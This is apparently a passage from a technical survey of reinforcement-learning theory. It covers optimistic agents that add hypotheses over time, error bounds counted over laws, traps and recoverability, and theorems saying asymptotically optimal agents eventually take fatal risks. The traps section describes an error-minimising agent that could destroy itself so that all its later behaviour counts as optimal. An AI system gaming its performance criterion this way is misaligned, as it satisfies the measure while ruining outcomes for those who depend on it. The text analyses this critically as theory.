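Sunehag and Hutter's theorem for the deterministic case assumes that the truth is on the list, that ε = 0, and that the agent removes exactly the environments that experience contradicts. It has three main conclusions:

- At every step, m(h_t, 0) ≤ n(h_t, 0) + C, where C is the number of steps before the truth enters.
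- The count n(h_t, 0) falls below N(t) infinitely often, so every environment on the list eventually enters.
- If the agent also delays new environments whenever the total number introduced would exceed N(t), the count stays within the budget at every step. The share of steps with errors then tends to zero, provided that N(t)/t does.

The last conclusion gives weak asymptotic optimality.

The error bound follows from the agent's optimism. Once the true hypothesis is in the set, it stays there, because its predictions are always right. From then on, the agent can make errors only at inconfidence points.

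The agent eventually adds every environment. To see why, suppose that from some step on the count never fell below the budget N(t). The agent would then add no more hypotheses, so its set would stay finite. At each inconfidence point, two hypotheses predict different rewards for the action the agent takes, so at least one is wrong and the agent removes it. Only finitely many such points could then occur, but N(t) grows without limit, so the count must eventually fall below it.

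The same argument shows that the agent can't have more inconfidence points than environments introduced. If at most N(t) environments are introduced by time t, there are at most N(t) inconfidence points, and the share of errors is at most (N(t) + C)/t.

Without the cap, the count may exceed the budget for a long time. Suppose all the environments on the list agree for the first 10,000 steps. The agent has no inconfidence points, so it adds one environment per step. If these environments then start to disagree, experience may contradict them one at a time, causing nearly 10,000 inconfidence points when the budget √t is only about 100.

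### What a slower budget costs

The designer can make errors accumulate more slowly by adding hypotheses more slowly, but this also delays the true one. If the true hypothesis is 100th on the list and the agent can add at most N(t) hypotheses by time t, it can't add the true one until N(t) reaches 100.

| Budget N(t) | Earliest step at which the 100th environment enters | Budget at step 1,000,000 |
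|---|---|---|
| t^0.9 | About 170 | About 251,000 |
| √t | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| log₂ t | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ | About 20 |

With the budget √t, if the truth enters as early as possible, the agent makes at most about 11,000 errors in its first million steps: 10,000 before the truth enters and 1,000 from the budget. With log₂ t, the budget allows only 20 inconfidence points in that time, but the truth has still not entered, so every step may be an error. The logarithmic budget has a better long-run rate, but the truth enters so late that the bound on total errors is smaller than with √t only after about 2²⁰⁰ steps. For any realistic lifetime, √t is therefore the better choice here.

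An agent that knew its hypotheses already included the true environment could stop adding environments and avoid further errors. But it usually can't know this, because environments it has not yet considered may fit the same past and predict a different future.

When γ is above 0, a new environment can cause errors before any contradiction. It may change the best available plan, so that the agent abandons its old plan halfway. This change already affects the agent's value some steps earlier. Sunehag and Hutter say that each environment added after the truth can cause ε-errors for at most two effective horizons, one before it enters and one before a contradiction. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is about 60 errors per environment. Under the budget √t, a thousand environments could enter in a million steps and cause 60,000 errors, or 6% of the steps, in addition to the errors made before the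 truth enters. The share still tends to zero as t grows.

### Stochastic environments

For stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove a weaker theorem, in which the agent never removes an environment from its list. They assume that each environment on the list meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition for merging with the true environment μ, as a Bayesian mixture does if it gives μ some weight. They also assume that after every history, some environment on the list is optimistic for μ.

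They conclude that for any ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a finite C such that m(h_t, ε) ≤ n(h_t, ε) + C at every step, and that every environment on the list is eventually added.

The proof uses merging instead of contradiction. While the set stays the same, the predictions of all its members merge with those of μ along the agent's path, and therefore with each other. A fixed finite set thus produces only finitely many inconfidence points, so the growing budget eventually allows another environment to be added. Once the set always contains an optimistic environment and its members' predictions are close enough to those of μ, errors can occur only at inconfidence points.

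The optimism assumption must be stronger than stated. It allows a different environment to be optimistic after each history, but the proof requires a time after which the working set always contains an optimistic one. Suppose up always gives reward 1/2 and down always gives reward 1. The kth environment on the list predicts the right reward for up and predicts that down gives reward 1 at step k. It also predicts that down gives reward 1 at every other step with probability 10%, and otherwise gives 0 at every other step. If the kth environment enters the working set just after step k, the agent always plays up. Its hypotheses agree about up, so it has no inconfidence points, yet it makes an error at every step. The problem disappears if one environment on the list remains optimistic for μ from some time onward.

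### The missing bound on doubt

Even with this stronger assumption, the theorem does not show that the share of errors tends to zero. Sunehag and Hutter point out that after a long period of agreement, a new environment may cause a finite but very long stretch of inconfidence. They have no bound on its length, so they can't choose a budget that keeps the average low.

For example, suppose the left lever pays out with probability 0.5 and the right lever with probability 0.4. For a million steps, all the agent's hypotheses describe both levers correctly, and it pulls only the left one. It then adds a mixture that gives the true environment a weight of 10^(−100,000) and puts the rest on an environment where the right lever pays out with probability 0.6. The agent now pulls the right lever, and it takes about 2.8 million pulls for the evidence to overcome the true environment's low initial weight.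 By then, about three quarters of all its steps have been errors for ε = 0.05.

The cap on introductions doesn't prevent this, because an inconfidence point no longer removes a hypothesis. If N(t)/t tends to zero, the budget rule ensures only that the share of inconfidence points returns close to zero infinitely often, and the share may rise again between those times.

Sunehag and Hutter propose removing implausible stochastic environments as well. They suggest a test from the adaptive k-meteorologists algorithm of Diuk, Li and Leffler, which removes one of two environments after the two have disagreed strongly enough a certain number of times. That number depends on how confident the designer wants to be that the test removes the right one. In the deterministic case, one disagreement is enough. A limit on disagreements would also limit the inconfidence that each new environment can cause.

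The agent would also have to reduce ε as it adds environments, since otherwise, like MERL, it might stay slightly below the optimum forever. The designer must make the tests stricter over time, because a fixed chance of wrongly removing the true environment each time the agent adds a new one would accumulate. Both changes require more observations per environment, so the agent would have to add environments more slowly.

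Sunehag and Hutter left this proof for future work. *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) extends their treatment of partial hypotheses to stochastic environments, which is a different problem.

Other agents achieve asymptotic guarantees for countable stochastic classes by keeping weights on the whole list of hypotheses. Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, which implies that its expected average gap tends to zero. But Thompson sampling draws from all its hypotheses, so this result doesn't show that an optimistic agent with a growing finite set of hypotheses would succeed.

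A closer parallel is learning in environments that become MDPs under a suitable summary of the history. The learner has a set of candidate maps from histories to states, only some of which produce an MDP. *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning (2014)* reports that researchers have extended regret bounds for this problem to infinite sets of maps. According to Sunehag and Hutter, Nguyen and colleagues did this by adding maps one at a time.

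Leike and colleagues give the achievable regret as T^(2/3) after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, regret after a million steps is 10,000, an average loss of 0.01 per step. The result applies to average reward without discounting and requires the MDP to be weakly communicating, which roughly means that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Adding hypotheses gradually can therefore have a definite regret rate in this narrower setting, but the result doesn't give the missing bound for general environments.

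### The order of the list as a prior

The theorems hold for any order of the list, but the order determines how long it takes for the true environment to be added to the agent's hypotheses. With a cap of √t, the environment in position k enters no earlier than step k², so designers should put the environments they consider likely near the front.

Listing environments by program length favours simple ones, as the universal prior does, but penalizes complexity more heavily. About a million programs are shorter than 20 bits, so if the agent considers only √t environments at step t, it may not add one that needs 20 bits until about step 10¹². Under the universal prior, that environment has a weight of about 2^(−20), which 20 observations can offset if each is twice as probable under it as under the alternatives.

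However, a badly ordered list does less lasting harm than a bad prior. A Bayesian agent whose prior gives too little weight to the better lever may never try it. The agent with a budget eventually considers every environment on its list, though perhaps too late to be useful.

A fixed order also ignores what the agent has learned since the designer wrote the list. Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, instead describe an ideal process that draws new hypotheses at random. Their hypotheses are laws, which may predict only some features of the next observation. The probability of suggesting a law τ, given the history h_t and the set T_t of laws suggested so far, is

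Pr(τ considered | T_t) · Pr(τ true | h_t).

The first factor is 2^(−K(τ | T_t)), where K(τ | T_t) is the length of the shortest program that produces τ when given the earlier suggestions. This makes simple laws, and small variations on laws the agent already has, more likely to be added. The second factor is the probability that τ is true given the evidence.

Suppose a law takes 30 bits to describe from scratch but only 5 bits as a variation on an earlier law. Once the agent has the earlier law, the probability that it considers the new one rises from about one in a billion to 1 in 32. If the new law has only a 1% chance of being true given the evidence, the probability that the agent suggests it is about 1 in 3,200. Sunehag and Hutter give the similar example of a law that reverses an earlier law's prediction. The agent is more likely to consider this law once it has the earlier one, but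 still unlikely to suggest it if the data support the earlier law.

Drawing hypotheses at random can also guarantee that the agent eventually adds the true one. If the chance of drawing it never falls below 1 in 1,000 on each draw, the agent adds it with probability 1, after at most 1,000 draws on average. Unlike a fixed list, this process can add a hypothesis sooner when evidence supports it, including evidence the agent collected before it had considered that hypothesis.

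The process that generates hypotheses implicitly represents the agent's prior, so the agent never has to store a weight for every possible hypothesis. No program can compute K exactly, so a practical agent would need an approximation. Sunehag and Hutter mention evolutionary algorithms and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for drawing samples from a probability distribution. In MDPs, the BOSS algorithm (Best of Sampled Set) already draws a finite set of environments from its current beliefs and combines their most favourable predictions.

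Sunehag and Hutter also use this process as a model of science, where researchers test only the theories that someone has thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that unconceived alternatives cast doubt on whether it is rational to believe current theories. Sunehag and Hutter reply that science can still meet a weaker standard of rationality if better-supported theories are more likely to appear and experiments eventually refute the false ones. A false theory may still survive for a long time because it is useful and people act in ways that keep confirming it.

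## Bounds that count laws instead of environments

A designer usually needs a long list of environments to be sure that it includes the true one. Twenty yes-or-no facts generate about a million environments, for which the linear bound is about 31 million errors when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. An agent that acts once per second could make an error at every step for about a year without exceeding that bound.

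Bounds for Markov decision processes (MDPs) are much lower. Suppose a deterministic MDP has ten states and two actions, and the reward is a known function of the state the agent reaches. Each of the 20 state-action pairs can lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10²⁰ possible environments. But trying an action once in a state shows where it leads, which rules out nine tenths of the remaining environments. An optimistic agent's hypothesis can therefore fail at most 20 times, once for each pair.

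Sunehag and Hutter want the same effect without the Markov assumption. They build environments from smaller parts, called laws, so that when an agent discards a law, it also discards every environment that contains that law.

### Laws and the environments they generate

An observation is now a list of m features, one of which is the reward. A deterministic law is a function that takes a history and an action and returns, for each feature, either a value or the symbol ⊥, which means "no prediction". A law may cover only some features, only some situations, or both.

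Laws can also refer to the distant past. For example, a law may predict that a door opens when the agent pushes it, provided the agent has ever pressed a certain button. If the latest observation doesn't show whether the agent has pressed the button, an MDP with that observation as its state can't represent this law.

Two conditions determine which laws fit together:

- A set of laws is complete if, for every history, action and feature, at least one law in the set makes a prediction.
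- A set is coherent if no two of its laws ever predict different values for the same feature in the same situation.

A complete and coherent set of laws defines exactly one environment, because completeness gives every feature a value and coherence ensures that each feature has only one. A larger set T generates the class M(T), which contains the environments defined by the complete and coherent subsets of T. T itself usually contains competing laws and so is not coherent.

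In Sunehag and Hutter's example, each observation consists of m binary features that stay constant over time. Each feature has two laws, one for each value, so 2m laws generate 2^m environments. The agent sees all the features at once, so its first observation identifies the true environment. Learning takes longer when each action reveals only one fact, as with levers.

Sunehag and Hutter compare laws to Learning Classifier Systems, an older family of methods that combine many rules, each for a limited context. Those systems were developed heuristically and mostly predict returns, whereas laws predict observations, which makes it possible to prove guarantees.

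### The bound

Suppose a safe lever always pays 0.6, and each of 20 other levers either always pays 1 or never pays. Each uncertain lever has two laws, one for each possibility, which predict nothing when the agent pulls a different lever. The safe lever has one law, so T has 41 laws. An environment consists of 21 of them, one per lever, so the 41 laws define 2²⁰ environments.

The agent discards every law that makes a wrong prediction, forms all the environments that the remaining laws generate, and acts optimistically. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, if the true environment belongs to M(T), the agent makes at most

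(|T| − l) · ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ)

ε-errors, where |T| is the number of laws and l is the smallest number of laws that defines an environment.

As with a finite list of environments, each contradiction of the current hypothesis accounts for at most one effective horizon of errors. Counting laws gives a tighter limit on the number of contradictions. When an environment makes a wrong prediction, at least one of its laws is wrong, and the agent permanently discards that law. The true environment has at least l laws, which are never wrong, so at most |T| − l contradictions can occur.

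In the lever example, this bound allows 41 − 21 = 20 contradictions instead of 1,048,575, and about 600 errors instead of 31 million. If all 20 uncertain levers are dead, the optimist meets 20 contradictions, because it tries every lever that might pay 1, more than 0.6. Each failure is an ε-error for ε = 0.05, since even one step without reward lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.54. A deterministic agent that leaves a lever untried would stay 0.4 below the optimum forever in the environment where only that lever pays.

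In this example, the optimist behaves the same with or without the laws. An environment fits the agent's experience exactly when all its laws do, so an optimist that starts with a list of all million environments considers the same candidates at every step and would also meet only 20 contradictions. Laws let the designer prove this in advance, and they let the agent store 41 laws instead of a million environments. The agent still has to find the best plan among all the combinations, and the theorem doesn't limit the computation this takes.

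Any finite class of environments fits this scheme, because each environment can serve as a single law that predicts everything. Then l = 1, and the bound is the same as before. Counting laws therefore can't remove the general lower bound, which grows with the number of environments.

The new bound can also be higher than necessary. In the MDP with ten states, there are 200 laws of the form "action a in state s leads to state s′", and an environment needs 20 of them. The theorem therefore bounds the number of contradictions at 180, but at most 20 can occur, because each new transition refutes nine laws at once.

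If the list of laws is infinite, Sunehag and Hutter say the agent can add laws over time, in the same way it adds environments.

### Why the laws must be coherent

If the designer dropped the coherence requirement, an environment could follow either of two conflicting laws at each step. For a single lever, the laws "pulling gives 1" and "pulling gives 0" would then generate every possible sequence of 0s and 1s. A pull that gave 0 would rule out only the environments that used the "gives 1" law for that pull. Other environments could still use that law for the next pull, so the agent could never discard it, and an optimistic agent would forever pull a lever that always gives 0.

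With coherence, an environment that contains the "gives 1" law has to follow it on every pull, so the agent can discard the law after one failure. But the designer has to write exceptions into the laws. "Birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" can't belong to the same environment, so the designer can replace the first law with "birds other than penguins fly".

### Stochastic laws

Sunehag and Hutter's *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* extends laws to random environments. A stochastic law gives probabilities for the features it predicts. To form an environment, one assigns each feature to a law that predicts it and multiplies the probabilities from the laws. Features assigned to different laws are therefore independent, given the history and the action. If rain and a wet street tend to appear in the same observation, a single law has to predict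 both.

The agent in their main theorem never discards a law, so the laws need not be coherent. The assignment of features to laws may also change with the history, so even a finite set of laws can generate infinitely many environments. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the value gap tends to zero with probability 1 under two assumptions:

- Each law dominates the true environment as far as its own predictions go.
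- After every history, the laws generate some environment whose optimal value is at least that of the true environment.

The theorem doesn't limit the number of errors, and the assumption of optimism is demanding. One of their examples is a law that estimates the probability of a 1 as

(a + 1/2)/(a + b + 1),

after a ones and b zeros. Suppose the agent uses this law for a lever that pays out with probability 0.7, and a safe lever always pays 0.6. The first estimate is 1/2, so the agent never tries the better lever and stays 0.1 below the optimum. A law with a higher starting estimate would make the agent try it, but an early run of losses could still push the estimate below 0.6.

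Sunehag and Hutter say that this estimator meets their absolute continuity condition, a slightly weaker requirement than domination, but strictly speaking it does not. If the true probability of a one is 0.7, the long-run share of ones is exactly 0.7 with probability 1, but the estimator assigns that event probability 0. Its predictions for any fixed number of future steps do converge if the agent keeps observing the feature, which should be enough under geometric discounting.

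Sunehag and Hutter also sketch an error bound for coherent stochastic laws when γ = 0 and the laws can generate the true environment. The agent tests pairs of laws with the k-meteorologists method, which they also suggest for whole environments. For k laws, accuracy ε and failure probability δ, each pair requires on the order of log(k/δ)/ε² disagreements, and the total is at most about k² times that. For the 40 laws about uncertain levers, k² is 1,600, still far below a million. They think it may be possible to replace k² with k. For γ above 0, a proof would also have to count errors that occur before a disagreement, as in the deterministic case.

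### Deterministic laws with a random background

A designer may know reliable laws for some features and only probabilities for others. In a computer game, for example, the agent may have a model of the background and need laws only for how objects behave. Sunehag and Hutter let a fixed background model supply probabilities for every feature that the deterministic laws don't predict. They state an error bound of the same form as before, with |T| in place of |T| − l.

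As stated, this bound can't hold with certainty, because when the agent can test a law may depend on chance. Suppose a safe lever gives a reward of 0.07, and waiting gives no reward but turns on a light with probability 0.01 per step. According to one law, a second lever always gives a reward of 1 once the light is on. According to a competing law, which is true, the second lever never gives any reward. A third law covers the remaining rewards.

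With γ = 0.9, waiting for the light is worth about 0.083 if the optimistic law is true, so the agent waits. Waiting is actually worth only about 0.005, so every waiting step is an ε-error for ε = 0.05. The bound for three laws is about 90 errors, but the agent waits 100 steps on average and has a 40% chance of waiting more than 90. Counting expected errors instead should give a valid bound that is larger by a factor of about 1/ε.

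### Covering a continuous class

Levers with unknown probabilities form an infinite class, since each probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that optimistic agents can be asymptotically optimal for compact classes too. Roughly, a class is compact if finitely many balls of similar environments can cover it, however small their radius, so the agent can work with only the balls' centres.

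For a single lever, every probability is within 0.05 of one of the ten centres 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. Twenty levers have 10²⁰ combinations of centres, and halving the radius multiplies that number by about a million. If each centre is instead treated as a separate law for one lever, 200 laws are enough, and halving the radius only doubles their number. Covering is therefore enough to make the class finite, but keeping the bound small also requires laws.

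Any fixed radius may also cause a permanent loss. If a lever pays out with probability 0.58 and the agent keeps only the centre, 0.55, it will prefer a lever that it knows pays out with probability 0.56 and lose an average of 0.02 per step.

### Maps from histories to states

Maps from histories to states can also reduce the number of hypotheses. Suppose a signal repeats the pattern red, red, green. The latest colour doesn't always determine the next one, but the last two colours do. A map that keeps the last two colours therefore turns this environment into an MDP.

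Longer memories are expensive. With four possible observations, keeping only the latest one gives four states, and keeping the last five gives 1,024. Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on regret in MDPs of the order of

√(D·S·A·T)

after T steps, with S states and A actions. The diameter D is the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. Ignoring constants, with D = 20 and two actions, the bound after a million steps is about 13,000 for four states and about 200,000 for 1,024 states. The agent has to be able to reach every state from every other, since otherwise D is infinite.

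A summary of histories can be useful even if it does not produce an MDP. Hutter (2016), in *Extreme State Aggregation beyond Markov Decision Processes*, shows that an agent can solve an associated MDP with as many states as the summary and use its policy in the original environment, as long as the original solution is approximately a function of the summarised states. The agent can therefore group histories if each action has nearly the same optimal value in all of them, even if different observations follow.

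This limits the number of states for every environment, however complex. Rounding each action's value to one of 20 levels gives at most 400 states with two actions, but up to 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, with ten. *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed and Hutter, 2021) therefore replaces each choice among many actions with a series of binary choices. An agent with 1,024 actions makes ten binary choices for each action it takes, which lengthens the planning horizon. The resulting upper bound on the number of states grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

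These results show that good summaries exist, but an agent still has to find one. Grouping histories by their optimal values requires knowing those values, which is what the agent is trying to learn. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, therefore limits his claim of optimal performance in a huge set of domains to agents with access to an appropriate summary. He also studies when Q-learning, which updates a table of action values after each reward, converges without the Markov property.

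A small number of states does not guarantee few errors either. If only one of N levers gives a reward, a single state is enough to represent the optimal policy, but the agent may still fail N − 1 times before finding that lever.

### Counting parameters and informative tests

*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses structure similar to laws in a narrower setting. In a factored MDP, the state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of them. Twenty binary variables give about a million states. But if each next value depends on two variables and a choice between two actions, 20 × 4 × 2 = 160 probabilities describe all the transitions. The paper proves regret bounds that are polynomial in the number of such parameters. Its algorithms need to know in advance which variables affect which.

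In Osband and Van Roy's setting, the environment restarts after each episode. *Entropic Regret I* gives a bound without restarts for deterministic MDPs with finitely many states, but it assumes there are no traps. The bound depends on the entropy of the prior and on a measure similar to the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for bandit problems. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of tests in which each result could still be a surprise given the earlier ones. Twenty independent levers, each with two possible effects, allow 20 such tests, and a uniform prior over the 2²⁰ combinations has 20 bits of entropy. *Dimensional Regret Without Resets* uses a version of the eluder dimension for stochastic environments, but its bound does not shrink when the prior has less entropy.

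Structure doesn't help if the agent can learn nothing about it from its observations. A proof in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of H steps with 2^(2H) possible observations at each step. A random labelling, unknown to the agent, gives 2^H of them a particular label. Even if the agent knows the labels of all earlier observations, the probability that a new observation has that label early in learning is about 2^(−H), or about one in a million for H = 20.

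### What the structure costs

Each of these assumptions excludes some environments, and the guarantee doesn't hold in those. Suppose lever 7 pays nothing on its first pull and 1 on every later pull, and the other uncertain levers never pay. No combination of the 41 laws describes this environment. The agent pulls lever 7 once, gets nothing and discards the law that lever 7 pays. It then settles on the safe lever and stays 0.4 below the optimum. The remaining laws correctly predict everything it observes from then on, so it never learns that lever 7 would now pay 1.

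The designer can include such levers by adding laws. The table compares three sets of laws for the 20 uncertain levers and leaves out the safe lever.

| What a lever may do | Laws | Environments | Contradictions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay or never pay | 40 | About 10⁶ | 20 |
| Start to pay on one of its first ten pulls, or never pay | 220 | About 7 × 10²⁰ | 200 |
| Follow any pattern for ten pulls, then repeat the tenth result | 400 | About 2 × 10⁶⁰ | 200 |

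The last row uses separate laws for each pull of each lever. It therefore allows no more contradictions than the row above, although it covers far more environments. But it doesn't cover a lever that starts to give reward on its eleventh pull, and an agent that relies on this set may abandon that lever one pull too early.

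## Traps: why few errors can accompany a ruined outcome

An agent that gives up on a lever too early can still go back to it, but some mistakes are permanent. An agent that makes one may satisfy every guarantee described so far and still earn almost no reward.

Asymptotic optimality and error bounds both depend on the value gap, which is the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value, both measured from the history the agent has produced. If a mistake lowers what every policy can achieve from then on, the optimal value falls along with the agent's and the gap closes.

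### Heaven and hell

In an example from Hutter, the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. In one environment, action 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and action 2 leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the other environment, the outcomes are swapped. Before acting, the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the two environments.

An agent that chooses wrongly has a value gap of 1 at the first step. The gap is 0 from the second step on, because no policy earns any reward in hell. The agent makes only one ε-error and is strongly asymptotically optimal, but it never receives any reward.

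The same example proves that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every environment. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action 1. Its expected value is p in one environment and 1 − p in the other, and at least one of these is at most 1/2. The best policy for each environment has a value of 1. If there are N actions and only one leads to heaven, there are N possible environments, and in at least one of them the agent reaches heaven with probability at most 1/N. A better learning rule wouldn't help, because the agent must choose before it has any evidence.

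In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to any criterion that compares the agent only with what is still possible after its earlier errors. They point out that a robotic vehicle can't compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

### Errors that end all later errors

Sunehag and Hutter make the same point about their own error bounds. An agent that can destroy itself can make all its later behaviour optimal by doing so, so they warn that aiming only to minimise errors can be a very bad idea.

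For example, suppose one of 1,024 levers always gives a reward of 1, the others give none, and a button ends all reward forever. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, an agent that searches for the rewarding lever may make 1,023 ε-errors, while an agent that presses the button at the first step makes only one. The searching agent loses at most 1,023 in total reward, but the agent that pressed the button loses 1 at every step forever.

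An optimistic agent wouldn't press this button, because every candidate environment predicts that it leads to nothing. But optimism is dangerous when a candidate environment predicts high reward from an action that is actually a trap. Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.6. The right lever always gives 0.9 in environment A, but in environment B pulling it once ends all reward. A Bayesian agent pulls right only if it gives A a weight above 2/3. The optimistic agent pulls right as long as A remains in its set of candidates, however unlikely A is. If B is true, the optimistic agent makes one ε-error and loses 0.6 per step forever.

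### When the agent can always recover

The guarantees do imply good performance if the best achievable value never changes. An agent whose value is close to the best achievable from its current history is then also close to the best achievable at the start. With a bound of 300 ε-errors, for example, the agent's value is within ε of the best value achievable at the start on all but at most 300 steps.

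Sunehag and Hutter name two kinds of environment in which the agent can always recover, ergodic MDPs and value-stable environments. Roughly, an environment is value-stable if the best value is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions, and it needn't be Markov. They take this second kind from Ryabko and Hutter's *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008).

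*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* proves that, for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible value in every member. The class of all value-stable environments is uncountable, so the result doesn't provide one policy for all of them. It does cover environments that no partially observable MDP with finitely many states can represent.

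Leike and colleagues use a condition that takes discounting into account. It compares an agent that follows the optimal policy π⋆ from the start with one that follows some other policy π until step t and only then switches to π⋆. An environment μ is recoverable if

sup_π | E_π⋆[V⋆(μ, h_t)] − E_π[V⋆(μ, h_t)] | → 0 as t grows,

where the subscript of E names the policy that produced h_t. Even after the worst possible start, switching to the optimal policy must eventually recover nearly all of the value. Ergodicity requires the agent to return to earlier states whatever policy it follows, while recoverability only requires that the optimal policy can repair the damage.

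Whether an environment is recoverable depends on the discount. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step at a charging station and nothing elsewhere, and it can wander up to ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, the optimal value is 1 at the station and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, ten steps away. This 0.65 difference doesn't shrink over time, so the environment isn't recoverable, even though the robot can always walk back. With weights e^(−√k)/√k, the next ten steps account for about 15% of the remaining weight at step 1,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. The value lost by walking back therefore tends to zero, and the environment is recoverable.

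The same holds for every weakly communicating partially observable MDP with finitely many states, if the horizon grows without limit. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that geometric discounting makes their condition very strong, because the environment must then allow ever faster recovery.

### From asymptotic optimality to regret

Regret compares the agent with the best policy followed from the start, so it does penalize falling into a trap. Leike and colleagues prove that an agent's regret after m steps, divided by m, tends to zero if:

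- the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean,
- the environment is recoverable,
- every discount weight is positive,
- the weights decrease over time, and
- the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

The proof starts from a late step t. By recoverability, the histories that any two policies have produced by then offer nearly the same optimal value on average. The agent achieves nearly all of the optimal value from its own history. No other policy can therefore expect much more discounted reward from step t onward than the agent does. If the difference is below ε from some step t₀ on, a lemma bounds the undiscounted regret after m steps by

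t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where H_m is the effective horizon at step m for the tolerance ε. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the regret after a million steps is at most about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. The theorem gives no way to calculate t₀, so it doesn't tell a designer how long the agent will take to reach this level.

The heaven and hell example shows why the environment must be recoverable. Otherwise, even the optimal discounted policy may have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step and a reward of 1 for ten steps followed by nothing. With γ = 0.9, the second option has the higher value, about 0.65. But after a million steps its total reward is 10, compared with 500,000 for the first.

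The conditions on the weights prevent a mismatch between discounted value and undiscounted reward. If the weights of all even steps were zero, an agent could earn nothing at those steps without lowering its value. Small weights cause a similar problem if they alternate with large ones. If each even step has a thousandth of the weight of the next odd step, an optimal agent will give up a reward of 1 at the even step to gain 0.01 at the odd one.

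The last term of the bound contains the horizon and covers rewards the agent gives up before step m for the sake of later ones. With weights 1/(k(k+1)) and ε = 0.05, the horizon at step m is 19m, so the bound exceeds m and is useless. Leike and colleagues also warn that if the horizon grows in proportion to time, the agent might infinitely often explore for a fixed fraction of the horizon, each time adding regret comparable to its total so far.

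Thompson sampling is optimal in mean under any of these discounts, so its regret grows more slowly than time in every recoverable environment of its class. This result does not apply to environments with traps.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent keeps taking fatal risks

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in a large enough class may not just fail to avoid traps but seek them out. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue from three premises:

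1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments.
2. The true environment μ is one of them, and it contains no heaven: the agent's value doesn't approach 1, the highest possible.
3. Destruction stays accessible. A recognizable situation keeps recurring in which some computable plan of k steps would destroy the agent with probability at least ε, for a fixed ε above zero.

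They conclude that the agent destroys itself with probability 1.

For example, suppose the agent keeps returning to an icy bridge that leads nowhere, and each crossing has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. If the agent crosses only five times, let ν be an environment that is identical to μ until a sixth crossing, after which every reward is 1. The agent sees the same things in ν as in μ, so it also stops after five crossings in ν. Whenever it returns to the bridge, crossing would have a value of 1 in ν, but the agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed amount. The gap in ν therefore doesn't tend to zero, which contradicts the first premise.

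The same argument works for any finite number of crossings, so the agent must cross infinitely often. The proof extends to plans of several steps by induction, because once the agent has started a plan infinitely often, heaven might lie one step further on. The probability of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which for the bridge is about 37% after 100 crossings and 0.004% after 1,000.

According to the theorem, every event, not only destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They concede that this word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they think an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary ability before it became unable to destroy itself.

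### How far the premises hold

The first premise is the easiest for a designer to give up. It requires the agent to take seriously every environment in which a fatal action has a hidden reward. An optimistic agent with a short list of hypotheses crosses the bridge only if one of them predicts a reward there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter similarly consider it reasonable that AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, and realized that he could never safely find out.

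The second premise allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as its value doesn't approach the maximum. If the best lever gives a reward of 0.9 on a scale that runs to 1, there is no heaven. A designer could stop the exploration by giving the agent near-maximal rewards forever, but that would amount to freezing its policy.

The third premise can fail if the bridge becomes safer over time. If the nth crossing is fatal with probability 1/(n + 1)², the agent has an even chance of surviving infinitely many crossings. Destruction then counts as inaccessible because the bridge has become safer, even though the agent has lost no ability. The term "incapacitated" can therefore be misleading.

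The theorem also gives no bound on how long the agent may survive. Suppose an agent crosses the bridge with probability 1/t at step t. Its chance of survival is about 87% over the first million steps and falls to one half only after about 10³⁰ steps. An agent that explores rarely enough may survive any realistic period of use, but it would also learn about safe actions very slowly.

For weakly optimal agents, the paper states a similar theorem in which the dangerous situation must recur in a positive share of all steps. Under geometric discounting, this version seems to need a further condition for long plans. Suppose that up always gives 0.5, down gives 0, and 20 downs in a row are fatal. With γ = 0.9, a heaven reached by 20 downs would be worth only 0.12 to an agent that hasn't started on them. An agent could therefore always turn back after 19 downs and still be weakly optimal, provided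 it rarely gets that far. A strongly optimal agent can't do this, because its gap must also vanish at the rare steps when one more down would reach such a heaven. At those steps, going down would be worth 0.9 and turning back at most 0.5.

### Caution before optimism

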